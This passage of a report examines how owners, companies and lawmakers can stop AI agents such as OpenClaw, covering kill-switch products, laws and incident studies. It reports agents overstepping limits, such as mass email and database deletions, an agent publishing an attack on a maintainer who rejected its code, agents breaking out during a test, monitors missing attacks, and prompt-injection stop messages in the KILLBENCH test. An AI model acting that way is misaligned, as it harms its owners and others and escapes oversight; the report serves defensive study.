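Trend Micro, which sells security products, calls this "a genuine architectural win" but points out that OpenShell doesn't judge what an allowed request means. If the rules let one agent send requests to another, a harmful instruction gets through as easily as a harmless one. OpenShell also doesn't protect an agent's memory from false information planted by an attacker. Trend Micro has a commercial interest in pointing out these gaps, and its examples come from companies with many agents, but its main point also applies to the Mac mini. An owner who wants newsletters deleted has to allow deletions, and OpenShell can't tell whether the agent is deleting a newsletter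 or an email from the bank.

OpenShell also takes some skill to use. According to a guide Nvidia updated in October 2026, installation takes 30 minutes, plus the time to download a model, and requires knowledge of the Linux command line and Docker. The guide covers two of Nvidia's own computers, the smaller of which has 128 gigabytes of memory. NemoClaw is easier because, according to Nvidia, it installs OpenClaw inside OpenShell with one command and runs on ordinary PCs with Nvidia graphics cards. OpenShell's file restrictions rely on a Linux feature, so they can't restrict an agent that runs directly on macOS.

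The guide also advises owners never to connect real accounts. That is sensible for an experiment, but it rules out tasks that need those accounts, such as tidying the owner's mailbox.

Sentry, the hardware part of Nvidia's design, runs on a separate processor called BlueField. It watches the agent from outside the computer the agent is using, so it should keep working even if the agent takes over that computer. Lockwood's *Vera BlueField-4 STX* describes a related storage product that inspects file and network traffic and the computer's memory, then alerts another system or refuses the request itself.

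Nvidia promises "millisecond-scale quarantine" with BlueField, but that speed helps only once something has detected that the deletions are wrong. BlueField is also for data centres. The nearest equivalent in a home is a smart plug, which is just as independent of the computer but can't detect anything.

### Permission that runs out

An agent can be set up to stop unless its owner keeps renewing its permission, for instance by answering an hourly prompt on their phone. Every method in the first table requires the owner to act to stop the agent.

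If the owner were prompted to renew the agent's permission every hour, the agent on the Mac mini could still delete up to 6,000 emails before its permission ran out. To limit the loss to 600, the owner would have to renew it every six minutes. Expiring permission is therefore poor protection against a fast mistake. It is more useful for stopping an agent that the owner has forgotten. For example, if permission to use Gmail ended at midnight, the seven o'clock job would fail the next morning.

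The system also has to stop the agent when the permission is missing or unreadable. Hemingway's first switch instead lets the program keep running if it can't find the setting that tells it to stop. The example stores this setting in an environment variable, which is convenient for a demonstration but bad for an emergency, because changes made from outside normally don't reach a program that is already running. Hemingway suggests a separate database for real use and recommends that a finished system stop when in doubt. Nvidia has a similar rule that a missing or outdated control should put the agent into a safer state chosen in advance.

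*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes a Washington think tank's proposal to build the off switch into hardware, using AI chips that run only with a valid licence.

A home user can set up a rough version with a router, since many routers have parental controls that limit the hours when a device can connect. If the router blocks both of the Mac mini's connections from 11 p.m. to 9 a.m., a hybrid agent can't reach its model or Gmail during that time unless the owner extends the allowed hours.

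### What companies can buy

CrowdStrike, a security company, started selling an "AI Kill Switch" on November 3, 2026. At launch, it could block an agent's access to its model through a gateway that the customer had connected, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026). CrowdStrike also plans for the switch to end agents on the computers where they run, but has given no date. Some coverage implied that it already could. Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) cites a report that security teams can now terminate an agent and stop it from restarting, but the company's announcement, quoted on the same page, says that the switch "will" do so.

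Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an Agent Kill Switch, which it claims instantly revokes an agent's tokens and works "even if the agent tries to evade it". But the steps in MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* explain only how to block the agent at the proxy through which it reaches its model.

A home user can do much the same thing by deleting a model key. In either case, a script that is already emptying a mailbox would keep running.

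Companies have a bigger advantage in noticing that an agent needs to be stopped. MuleSoft's customers register every agent under its own identity, and the software monitors the agents' traffic and flags suspicious behaviour for someone to review. If the agent on the Mac mini were flagged after one minute, using `/stop` would cut the loss to 150 emails, and removing Gmail access would cut it to 200. But MuleSoft's ready-made detectors cover leaked personal data, agents that exceed their permissions, and prompt injection, so a company would have to write its own rule to catch wrongly deleted newsletters. By default, the software also waits an hour before repeating the same alert, so if someone missed one, 6,000 emails could be lost before the next.

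MuleSoft leaves the decision to a person, while other companies stop the agent by default. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a feature that can automatically disable a trigger that keeps starting an agent on the same records. Scribner reports that OpenAI now requires its staff to pause any of its own agents that seems suspicious unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Thirty minutes would be too long for the Mac mini, where 3,000 emails would be lost in that time, but the rule prevents an agent from continuing to run merely because nobody has decided what to do.

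Even in companies, fewer than half of 306 heads of security could identify every agent running in their organisation, according to a survey cited by MuleSoft. A purchased off switch also can't undo what an agent has already done. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, calls it "an emergency brake, not a rewind button", according to Slashdot.

### A set-up list for a new owner

1. Let the agent move emails to the trash but not delete them permanently, and check what each of its other keys allows. PocketOS's agent deleted a database with a token meant for web domains.
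2. Keep a backup that the agent can't reach. PocketOS's backups were on the volume that the agent deleted.
3. Give the agent its own model key with an enforced spending limit, and leave the list of fallback models empty. Otherwise a loop can run up a bill for days, and an agent that loses one model can switch to another.
4. Save `/stop` as a text shortcut on the phone. None of Yue's three orders was on OpenClaw's list of stop phrases.
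5. Bookmark Google's page of linked apps and write down the name under which the agent appears. In a hurry, it is easy to remove the wrong link.
6. Plug the Mac, but not the router, into a smart plug, and turn off automatic login. The plug works when the gateway has frozen, and the agent won't start again as soon as the power returns.
7. Schedule jobs for times when someone is awake and likely to notice a problem. The seven o'clock job deleted 3,000 emails before the owner looked at the phone.
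8. Practise once from the phone. A remote-login shortcut without `--force`, for example, will fail.

Someone with time for only two of these should choose the first two, because they still help if nobody notices the damage until the next day.

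## What the law requires, and how often harmful systems were stopped

Every precaution on that list is left to the owner, because no law examined here requires the maker of an agent like OpenClaw to provide a working way to stop it. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Those seven address other problems, such as high-risk systems, illegal content and imminent danger to people's lives, and none is likely to give the owner of the Mac mini a better off switch.

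### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an off switch for AI agents. The people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and the system must then halt in a safe state. The provider, which is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must make this possible. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must suspend the system if it appears to present a risk. As Perez points out, the Act gives no public authority any power over the button, and it doesn't define a safe state. For an agent halfway through processing a mailbox, a safe state could mean anything from finishing the current batch to cancelling the seven o'clock job.

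The rule doesn't cover most personal agents because they aren't high-risk as the Act defines the term. High-risk AI includes AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, credit scoring and policing. The list doesn't include tasks like tidying a mailbox. The Act also doesn't count someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer.

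Being free and open-source wouldn't exempt OpenClaw from the Act if its use were high-risk. If an employer set it up to rank job applicants, for example, the employer would have turned a general tool into a hiring system. The Act could then treat the employer as the provider and require it to supply the stop button.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In spring 2026 the European Parliament and the member states backed a delay to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. On that timetable, even a company that buys a high-risk system can't insist on a stop button before December 2027.

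Article 93 of the Act could also stop a hybrid agent indirectly, because it lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As with the June 2026 withdrawal, the agent would lose one model and might switch to another. The agent's owner can't invoke this power, and the Commission wouldn't use it to stop one person's agent from sending newsletters.

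### Product liability and cyber resilience

Two other EU laws cover ordinary software, but they deal with compensation and security rather than stopping.

The new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, and it explicitly includes software. It applies to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026. It covers the destruction of data that the victim doesn't use professionally, so the loss of family photos could qualify. Newsletters in Gmail's trash probably wouldn't, because according to the directive's preamble, data the victim can recover for free doesn't automatically count as a loss.

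A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A court might decide that an agent is defective if its stop button doesn't work, which gives companies a reason to build a good one. But the owner would still have to prove the case, long after losing the files.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. OpenClaw is probably excluded, because a non-profit foundation gives it away. If a company built OpenClaw into a product it sold, that company could be liable for the defects. Muse's position is different, because a company can supply software commercially without charging for it.

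The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software and connected devices to set secure defaults, control access and fix vulnerabilities. Its reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, and most of its other requirements begin on December 11, 2027. Secure defaults might limit which files an agent can reach. But misjudging what counts as a newsletter isn't a security vulnerability, and the Act doesn't require an emergency stop for bad decisions.

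Open-source software is again mostly exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. The Act sets lighter duties for "open-source software stewards", organisations that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. The OpenClaw Foundation may be one. If so, it would need a security policy and have to cooperate with the authorities, but wouldn't face fines.

### The other binding rules

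Besides the EU AI Act, Perez counts six instruments with binding stop requirements:

| Rule | What it provides for | Would it help the Mac mini's owner? |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | A central government agency can require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown | No; it requires imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI (2026) | After an investigation, the science minister can order a company to end a breach of its safety duties | No; the emails would be gone before the investigation began |
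| Vietnam, Law on AI (in force since March 2026) | After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system | Only if losing a mailbox counts as a serious incident |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Providers must stop producing illegal content; regulators can suspend the service | No; the deletions aren't illegal content |
| China, measures on human-like AI (2026) | Providers must limit or stop a service when they discover a major security threat | Not for an ordinary mistake |
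| California, AI Transparency Act | Providers must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer disables the labelling of AI content | No |

Only the EU AI Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system while it is running. The other laws act on a service or on someone's right to use it. Unusually, the Korean law lets the government order users, as well as companies, to shut a system down. However, the minister can only recommend that developers build in an emergency shutdown, so a user might have no reliable way to obey the order.

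US states have concentrated on companion chatbots, which people talk to for company. Twelve states passed thirteen laws on them in eighteen months. The laws require operators to disclose that the user is talking to a machine and to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but none requires an operator to end a conversation. California and New York also require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Neither state's law gives anyone the power to interrupt the model.

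None of the instruments in Perez's survey is aimed specifically at personal agents. The survey identifies six places where someone could halt an agent. No law in force covers three of them: the servers the agent runs on, the processors in those servers, and the power supply. At home, the owner already controls the power. A more serious gap for the owner is that nobody is required to make sure OpenClaw's stop command also ends the background processes the agent has started.

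### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would require the largest AI companies to be able to do four things:

- stop a model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices, the company offers the system to others (for example, through a hosted service), and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

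OpenClaw's developers and anyone who runs the program at home almost certainly fall below both thresholds. The bill would instead apply to the large companies that supply the models for hybrid agents. Those companies can already refuse requests from a single account, as Google and Anthropic did with OpenClaw users.

The owner in town couldn't trigger the third capability under the bill, though it sounds like what they need, because the company or the government has to identify the account as a risk first. To cut off the agent's model, the owner would still have to delete the key.

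There is also an exemption for an entity that provides its technology "for personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only". It is probably meant to spare researchers and hobbyists, but read literally, it might also exempt a large company that offered only a personal agent. A company that also sold its model to businesses couldn't use the exemption.

In an emergency, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of the four actions. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

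The Secretary can give such an order only after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Others include a system interfering with an instruction to shut down and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. That last definition is broad enough that it could arguably cover what happened to Yue's inbox. But the process is heavy for such a small incident, because the Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

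The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to two incidents, the break-in at Hugging Face and the government's improvised use of export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bill's emergency power probably would not cover either. The bill excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, although they arguably left the test when they escaped. With Fable 5, researchers had found a way around the safeguards, but the emergency power applies only after an incident has occurred.

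Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. According to Perez, Moran was still its only cosponsor in early October, and the bill was with the House subcommittee on cybersecurity. Two California proposals with stop requirements have failed. One, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. The other would have paused a companion chatbot after a user's second sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a person had reviewed the conversation.

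### Why the UK government rejected a kill switch

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give a government minister emergency powers to turn off data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. According to Computer Weekly, 11 MPs supported it. Kelly (2026) reported on September 7, in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, that members of the House of Lords had also called for an emergency power. Howse (2026) reported on September 4, in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security.

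A week later the Cabinet Office rejected the idea. It said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC's report, notes that Parliament could still pass the proposal but is unlikely to because the government opposes it. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that a British switch would do little to protect people from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

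This argument is reasonable for attacks from abroad. It is weaker when the dangerous system is running in Britain, because blocking a hybrid agent's model would stop the agent even if the model's data centre were abroad, unless the agent could switch to another model. Neither side was discussing home agents. An owner in Leeds whose agent is deleting emails needs a stop button on their phone, which a minister's power over data centres wouldn't provide.

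On October 12 the AI minister instead promised plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, and said the government was considering how organisations could report near misses (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The statement included no power to shut a system down. The changes being considered for the bill concern essential services such as hospitals and utilities (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). A week later the government tabled an amendment on learning from AI cyber incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

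Reporting could eventually help home users if someone also collected their near misses. An owner who stops an agent after 50 emails has learned something useful about which way of stopping it works, but currently has no designated place to report it.

### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez also studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. The source was the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, as it stood in May 2026. It contained 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. Perez used 80 to develop a set of coding rules and had two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, apply the rules to the other 1,400 separately. They recorded three things about each incident:

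1. Was the AI system central to the harm? If not, the study excluded the incident.
2. What stopped the system, if anything?
3. If nothing did, could someone have stopped it, and what was missing?

Perez resolved disagreements by a fixed procedure and decided the hard cases personally. The first question excluded 187 incidents, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Withdrawing a product afterwards didn't count as a stop, so an event like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS would be in this group however quickly the company reacted.

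Of the 241 incidents in which the system was stopped, only 32 were stopped by technical means inside the system. Companies' own decisions accounted for 76, government orders for 58, courts for 41, and platforms or cloud providers for 34.

Separating agents from other systems changes the results. Perez counted a system as an agent if it pursued a goal over several steps with limited supervision. "Assistive" systems help a person make a decision. The numbers of unused stops in this table are the totals minus Perez's other figures.

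| | Not agents | Assistive systems | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |
| Something stopped the system | 155 (18%) | 48 (23%) | 38 (32%) |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 190 | 103 | 47 |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had the legal authority | 467 | 34 | 5 |
| A stop was possible, but the technology was missing | 71 | 25 | 30 |

For systems that weren't agents, what was missing was usually a legal means of stopping them. For years, for example, courts used the COMPAS software to predict reoffending. Critics documented its errors, but no institution was responsible for withdrawing it. In 30 of 35 cases involving agents, the missing means was technical. Requiring developers to build stops that work would therefore help more with agents than giving regulators new powers.

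But these agents have little in common with OpenClaw. Of the 30 cases with missing technology, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents. The better sensors that would help a self-driving car see a truck are no use to a program that keeps deleting emails, which needs a better stop command. Six cases are too few to show what software agents usually lack, let alone those that people run at home.

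Perez also acknowledges that the database contains only reported incidents. A stop that quietly prevented harm is less likely to be reported, so the 80% isn't the failure rate of off switches in general. The two AI coders agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of the retained incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. They were also less consistent about how autonomous a system was, and the comparison between agents and other systems depends on that judgement. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the coders had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult, and found that 5 needed correcting.

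The legal share also depends on how one classifies deepfakes and other fabricated content. Perez counted these cases as lacking a legal remedy, but accepts that someone else could reasonably blame the technology, since platforms can't reliably screen such content in advance. The classification affects the figures for agents much less, because most incidents involving agents caused physical harm.

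In 47 of the 82 incidents in which nothing stopped an agent, somebody could have stopped it with means already available. This may be the most relevant result for a home user. A law that guaranteed a stop button would have changed little in those 47 incidents unless it also made someone more likely to notice the problem and press the button in time.

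## Who should provide the off switch

A stop that nobody uses and a stop that doesn't exist need different remedies, from different people.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers what the makers of 30 prominent agents tell the public about stopping them. Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four can work unsupervised but have no documented stop: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. The other six fit neither description. Users of two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, can't easily step in once a task has started.

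On some business platforms, a customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw an agent from use. According to Scribner, MuleSoft's product gives operators finer control, letting them halt a single request, a session, one agent or a company's whole account.

The index describes documentation at the end of 2025 and doesn't include OpenClaw, which became popular a month later. Staufer and colleagues read manuals and tried demos but didn't test any of the 20 stops, and Khan's results give reason to doubt that they all work.

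### A duty at each place where an agent can be halted

Perez proposes that whoever controls a point where an agent can be halted should be required to keep a working stop there and use it when ordered. Someone else, such as a regulator, can give the order. The first, second and fourth columns of this table follow Perez, and the third applies the scheme to the Mac mini.

| Where | Who usually controls it | Who controls it for the Mac mini | What can carry on after a stop there |
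|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Model provider | Instructions the model has already given |
| Connections to tools and services | The organisation using the agent | The owner, and services such as Google | The agent program, which may retry or find another route |
| The machine running the agent program | The organisation using the agent, or a cloud company | The owner | A copy of the program started elsewhere |
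| The servers running the model | Model provider | Model provider | The agent program and any actions under way |
| The processors in those servers | Chip maker or regulator | Chip maker or regulator | Existing systems, because export controls cover buying chips, not running them |
| The power supply | Electricity company or data centre | The owner, at the wall socket | Orders, payments and messages already sent |

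At home, the owner controls at least part of three of the six places. If the law put the duty on whoever controls each place, someone running OpenClaw on a Mac mini would be responsible for making its stop work. Most owners can't build a stop, so for home agents that duty has to fall on companies and developers, even where the owner decides when to use it.

These parties would also have to cooperate, and no law in Perez's survey requires them to. Perez's example is the Conficker worm, a harmful program that began spreading between computers in 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but one participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

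For *What even is an AI kill switch?*, published in Scientific American in September 2026, Hall asked four specialists about the idea of a single switch. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "reductive" because so many connected technologies are involved. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School preferred "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely slow down a system. Mark Nitzberg, who runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, compared it with the one big switch in a factory and said that for AI this was more an aspiration than a reality. But Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, thought a local cutoff was probably trivial because "you literally unplug a cable."

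Vermeer and Baker disagree less than it seems, because Vermeer was talking about one site and called a worldwide stop almost impossible. You can unplug the Mac mini, but its agent also has accounts, helpers and a model elsewhere.

### The maker of the agent program

OpenClaw's developers are in the best position to make `/stop` end everything OpenClaw has started. Their program launches the background commands and helper agents and stores the seven o'clock job, so it can keep a list of them all. Anyone else has to find them first. Improvements needn't take long, either. The developers lengthened the list of stop phrases within two days of Yue's post.

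However, a frozen or hijacked program can't be relied on to stop itself. Perez would require the stop mechanism to work independently of the agent, which should not be able to decide whether a valid command applies to it. The agent's maker can meet that requirement by supplying a small second program. Khan's gate and DeadClaw's watchdog suggest that a single developer could build one.

A non-profit could also reasonably object to paying for a guaranteed emergency stop in software it gives away. EU law largely accepts that kind of argument for open-source projects. The argument is much less persuasive for a company that sells OpenClaw as part of a product, because it can use its revenue to pay for testing.

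### The model provider

Almost all the agents in the index use models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so these three companies could cut off most of them. The companies have staff on duty at night, and they can refuse an agent's requests without knowing where its computer is. Representatives Lieu and Moran chose to put the off switch with model providers in their AI Kill Switch Act.

But the provider can stop only work that needs another response from its model. A script the agent has already started can keep running, and an agent with a fallback can switch to a competitor's model.

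Vermeer doubts that companies would use such a switch even where building one is easy, because shutting down a system can hurt their competitiveness and disrupt their operations. Google and Anthropic did cut off OpenClaw users in 2026, but both were short of capacity at the time. This fits Vermeer's argument, since the cutoffs eased the companies' own shortage. A provider has no such reason to stop an agent that is wrecking its owner's mailbox while the owner pays full price for every request.

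Providers can also miss harmful behaviour. According to Scribner, Anthropic has said that 20 of 40 specially designed simulated attacks escaped its monitoring in all ten trials, and that it reliably caught only eight.

The provider's most useful duty would therefore be to act quickly once the owner decides to stop the agent, for example by making every deleted key stop working within a minute. In Leon's tests, Google's newer Gemini keys roughly met that standard, but its older keys didn't.

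### The services that hold the accounts

Every deletion in the Mac mini example has to go through Google, no matter which model chose the email or which process sent the request. So Google can stop scripts and local models that a model provider can't reach. It can also help repair the damage, because it keeps deleted emails in the trash.

It can't protect files on the Mac, and it has trouble telling an agent from its owner in a browser. Only 7 of the 30 agents in the index publish stable details that a website can use to recognise them. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. One, OpenAI's now-retired ChatGPT agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

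More signing would fix the technical problem but start a dispute over how much power websites should have over agents. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because its agent, Comet, didn't identify itself as one. Perplexity argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages for a user. A shop that can recognise agents can block a dangerous one when the agent's owner asks, but it can also block one that compares the shop's prices with a rival's.

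A law could require services to offer owners the first kind of block without giving services a general right to the second. Regulators would still have to decide when a shop has a legitimate reason to turn an agent away.

### The maker of the operating system

Arguably, Apple, Microsoft and the developers of Linux should provide the emergency stop for a home computer, because their software already starts, restarts and stops the gateway. A page in the computer's settings could list each agent, everything it has launched and everything it has scheduled, with a button that stops all of these and keeps them off. The button would work even if OpenClaw had frozen, and the owner wouldn't have to learn a different command for each agent. A matching button on the owner's phone would work when they were away from home.

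A script launched by an agent looks much like one launched by the agent's owner. The operating system could tell them apart by giving each agent a label when the owner installs it, and applying the same label to whatever the agent starts. OpenShell does something similar on Linux by keeping an agent and its scripts in one sandbox. A malicious program could avoid the label, but OpenClaw would have no reason to.

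Microsoft also sells its own agents, so a rival might fear that Microsoft would use the button to keep the rival's product off people's computers. Microsoft should therefore build the button, but only the computer's owner should be able to press it. Even then, the button wouldn't stop an agent running in the cloud or revoke credentials the agent had already copied elsewhere.

### The owner

The owner knows what the agent was supposed to do, which nobody else can reliably work out from the deletions it makes. The owner can also unplug the computer. If people choose to run an agent with access to their accounts, it is fair to expect them to learn how to stop it.

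But people don't always press a stop button that is within reach. In February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston and was caught in the steps. Riders passed for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and McCluskey died ten days later. Perez cites the case because an escalator is about the easiest machine to stop. The danger is visible, and nobody needs permission to press the button. The owner of an agent has fewer signs that something is wrong, because an agent makes no noise when it wrongly deletes an email.

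Kahana recommends deciding beforehand how to respond when something goes wrong, and both Kahana and Baker call for better monitoring. The owner can plan the response alone, but needs the maker's help with monitoring. A notification after the first 200 deletions would reach the owner in town after two minutes instead of five.

The owner's judgement also protects other people only if the owner cares about them.

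### The state

An opinion article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office argues that the law should require kill switches in advanced AI. Hall reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has floated the same idea. The strongest reason for involving the state is Vermeer's point about incentives. If stopping a system costs its operator money, a legal duty can make every competitor bear that cost too.

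Perez notes that regulators usually can't operate the stop themselves and have to order a company to do it. Nitzberg suggests a more direct method, in which every data-centre chip stops working unless it receives a message from the authorities each minute. This would stop agents that use cloud models, but not one that runs entirely on a Mac mini. A fault at the authority could also halt harmless services within a minute.

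*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) states the opposing view in its title. That could happen, for example, if an attacker gained control of the switch. Perez warns that a system which obeys anyone who sounds convincing can be "commandeered as easily as halted". Shutting down a system also does harm if a hospital or power company depends on it. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have made developers consider such disruption before a shutdown.

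When Anthropic complained about the June 2026 order, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe systems but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law could address this by stating who may give an order, what evidence they need, and how a company can challenge it.

None of this requires the state to stop home agents individually. For an agent on the Mac mini, it would be more useful to require model providers, account services and the makers of commercial agents to show that their stop controls work. The emergency power in H.R. 9917 is meant for much larger incidents.

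### Remote stops on a person's own computer

A remote off switch may also work for someone other than the owner. A company could use it against a competitor, a government could order the company to shut down a critic's agent, and a thief could turn off an agent that watches a security camera. The OpenClaw Foundation's slogan, "Your agent, your machine, your rules", appeals to people who worry about that kind of control.

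Perez would have the system check both who sent a stop command and whether that person may give it. Strict checks can delay a stop in an emergency, such as when the owner has to enrol a friend's phone before using Claude Code's remote control. A separate code that can only stop the agent would reduce this conflict between security and speed. A thief who stole the code could interrupt the newsletter clean-up but couldn't read an email or give the agent a new task. If stopping an agent suddenly would be dangerous, as with one controlling the heating for a frail relative, it would need stronger checks and a safe way to hand over control.

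Mistaken stops would mostly come from automatic detection. Suppose a company monitors a million agents a day and 100 of them are doing something their owners don't want. A detector that catches 80% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the others would stop 80 agents correctly and about 10,000 by mistake. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever harmless agents greatly outnumber harmful ones. A company would do better to alert the owner first and reserve automatic stops for actions that are hard to undo.

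Privacy is a reason to object to monitoring, not to the off switch. A company has to inspect an agent's work to judge whether it is harmful, but it can carry out the owner's order to stop the agent without reading anyone's email. With a hybrid agent, the model provider already receives the emails the agent reads, so asking the operating system's maker to watch them too would give a second company access.

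Finally, anyone can remove the stop from open-source code. Requiring OpenClaw's developers to include one would still help, because most people probably leave the default in place, and those who remove it put their own mailbox at risk. The requirement wouldn't help much against an owner who doesn't mind what the agent does to strangers.

### The agent called MJ Rathbun

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, software for drawing charts in the programming language Python, as a volunteer. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him explaining that the project accepts new code only when a person who understands it is involved. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh turned it down. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent, which appeared to be running on OpenClaw, responded with a link to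 a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh.

Shambaugh could not find out whose agent it was. Shambaugh's own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog, calls it "untraceable". The agent's activity on the code-sharing site GitHub showed that it had worked for 59 hours without a long break. It published the 1,100-word attack eight hours in and carried on for another 51.

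The owner later came forward anonymously. In a follow-up on The Shamblog, Shambaugh reports that the owner called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the owner told it "you should act more professional" and left it on. It was still running six days after the attack.

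The owner's story can't be checked, so it isn't certain that the agent acted alone. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that it did, a 20% chance that the owner directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

The owner had sensibly given the agent its own accounts and run it in a sandboxed virtual machine, so it couldn't leak the owner's personal data. But those precautions didn't protect Shambaugh. The owner could presumably have switched the agent off at any time, so a better stop button wouldn't have helped either.

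GitHub could have suspended the agent's account, though the program would have kept running. A model provider could have refused the agent's requests, but the owner used models from several companies, and no single company saw everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh eventually asked the owner to shut the agent down, and activity on its GitHub account stopped.

Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable, link them to their owners, hold those owners liable and require platforms to enforce these measures. Shambaugh argues that safeguards at the big AI companies won't reach open models on people's own computers.

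### Stopping a stranger's agent with text

A website's owner can't end a process on someone else's computer, but can choose the text that a visiting agent reads. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) introduced a test called KILLBENCH to find out whether such text can make a harmful agent stop. They gave agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting people's personal details or looking for security holes, to carry out on seven test websites. They put a stop message on the second page each agent visited and recorded whether the agent stopped there before doing any harm.

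The table gives the average result for four kinds of message. The middle column leaves out runs in which the agent refused before it saw the message. The last column shows how GPT-5.2 did on 250 harmless tasks. Without any message, it completed 79% of them.

| Message | Harmful runs stopped | Harmless tasks still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Text refined by trial and error to make the task seem illegitimate | 47% | 22% |
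| A direct instruction to halt | 46% | 0.8% |
| A legal warning | 23% | 1.6% |
| A string of characters found by automated search | 4% | 48% |

The messages that most often stopped harmful agents also ruined most of the harmless work. A site that used the direct instruction would effectively be closed to agents like the one tested.

Results also varied with the model. Averaged over all four messages, GPT-5.2 stopped in 46% of the harmful runs and Google's Gemma 4 in only 9%. When the agent's own instructions were to ignore stop messages, the best method worked 16% of the time. These figures are optimistic for a real website, because Lee and colleagues made sure every agent saw the message. They ran each combination only once and present the messages as a starting point for research, not as something to deploy.

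The method also relies on prompt injection, the trick Khan used to get a refund approved. Developers are trying to make agents resist it. If they succeed, agents will be safer for their owners but harder for websites to stop.

### Legal authority that can be withdrawn

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose to make other parties refuse the agent instead of persuading the agent to stop. Their scheme ties an agent's legal authority to a credential that someone can revoke:

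1. An independent registry records the agent and the person or company legally responsible for it.
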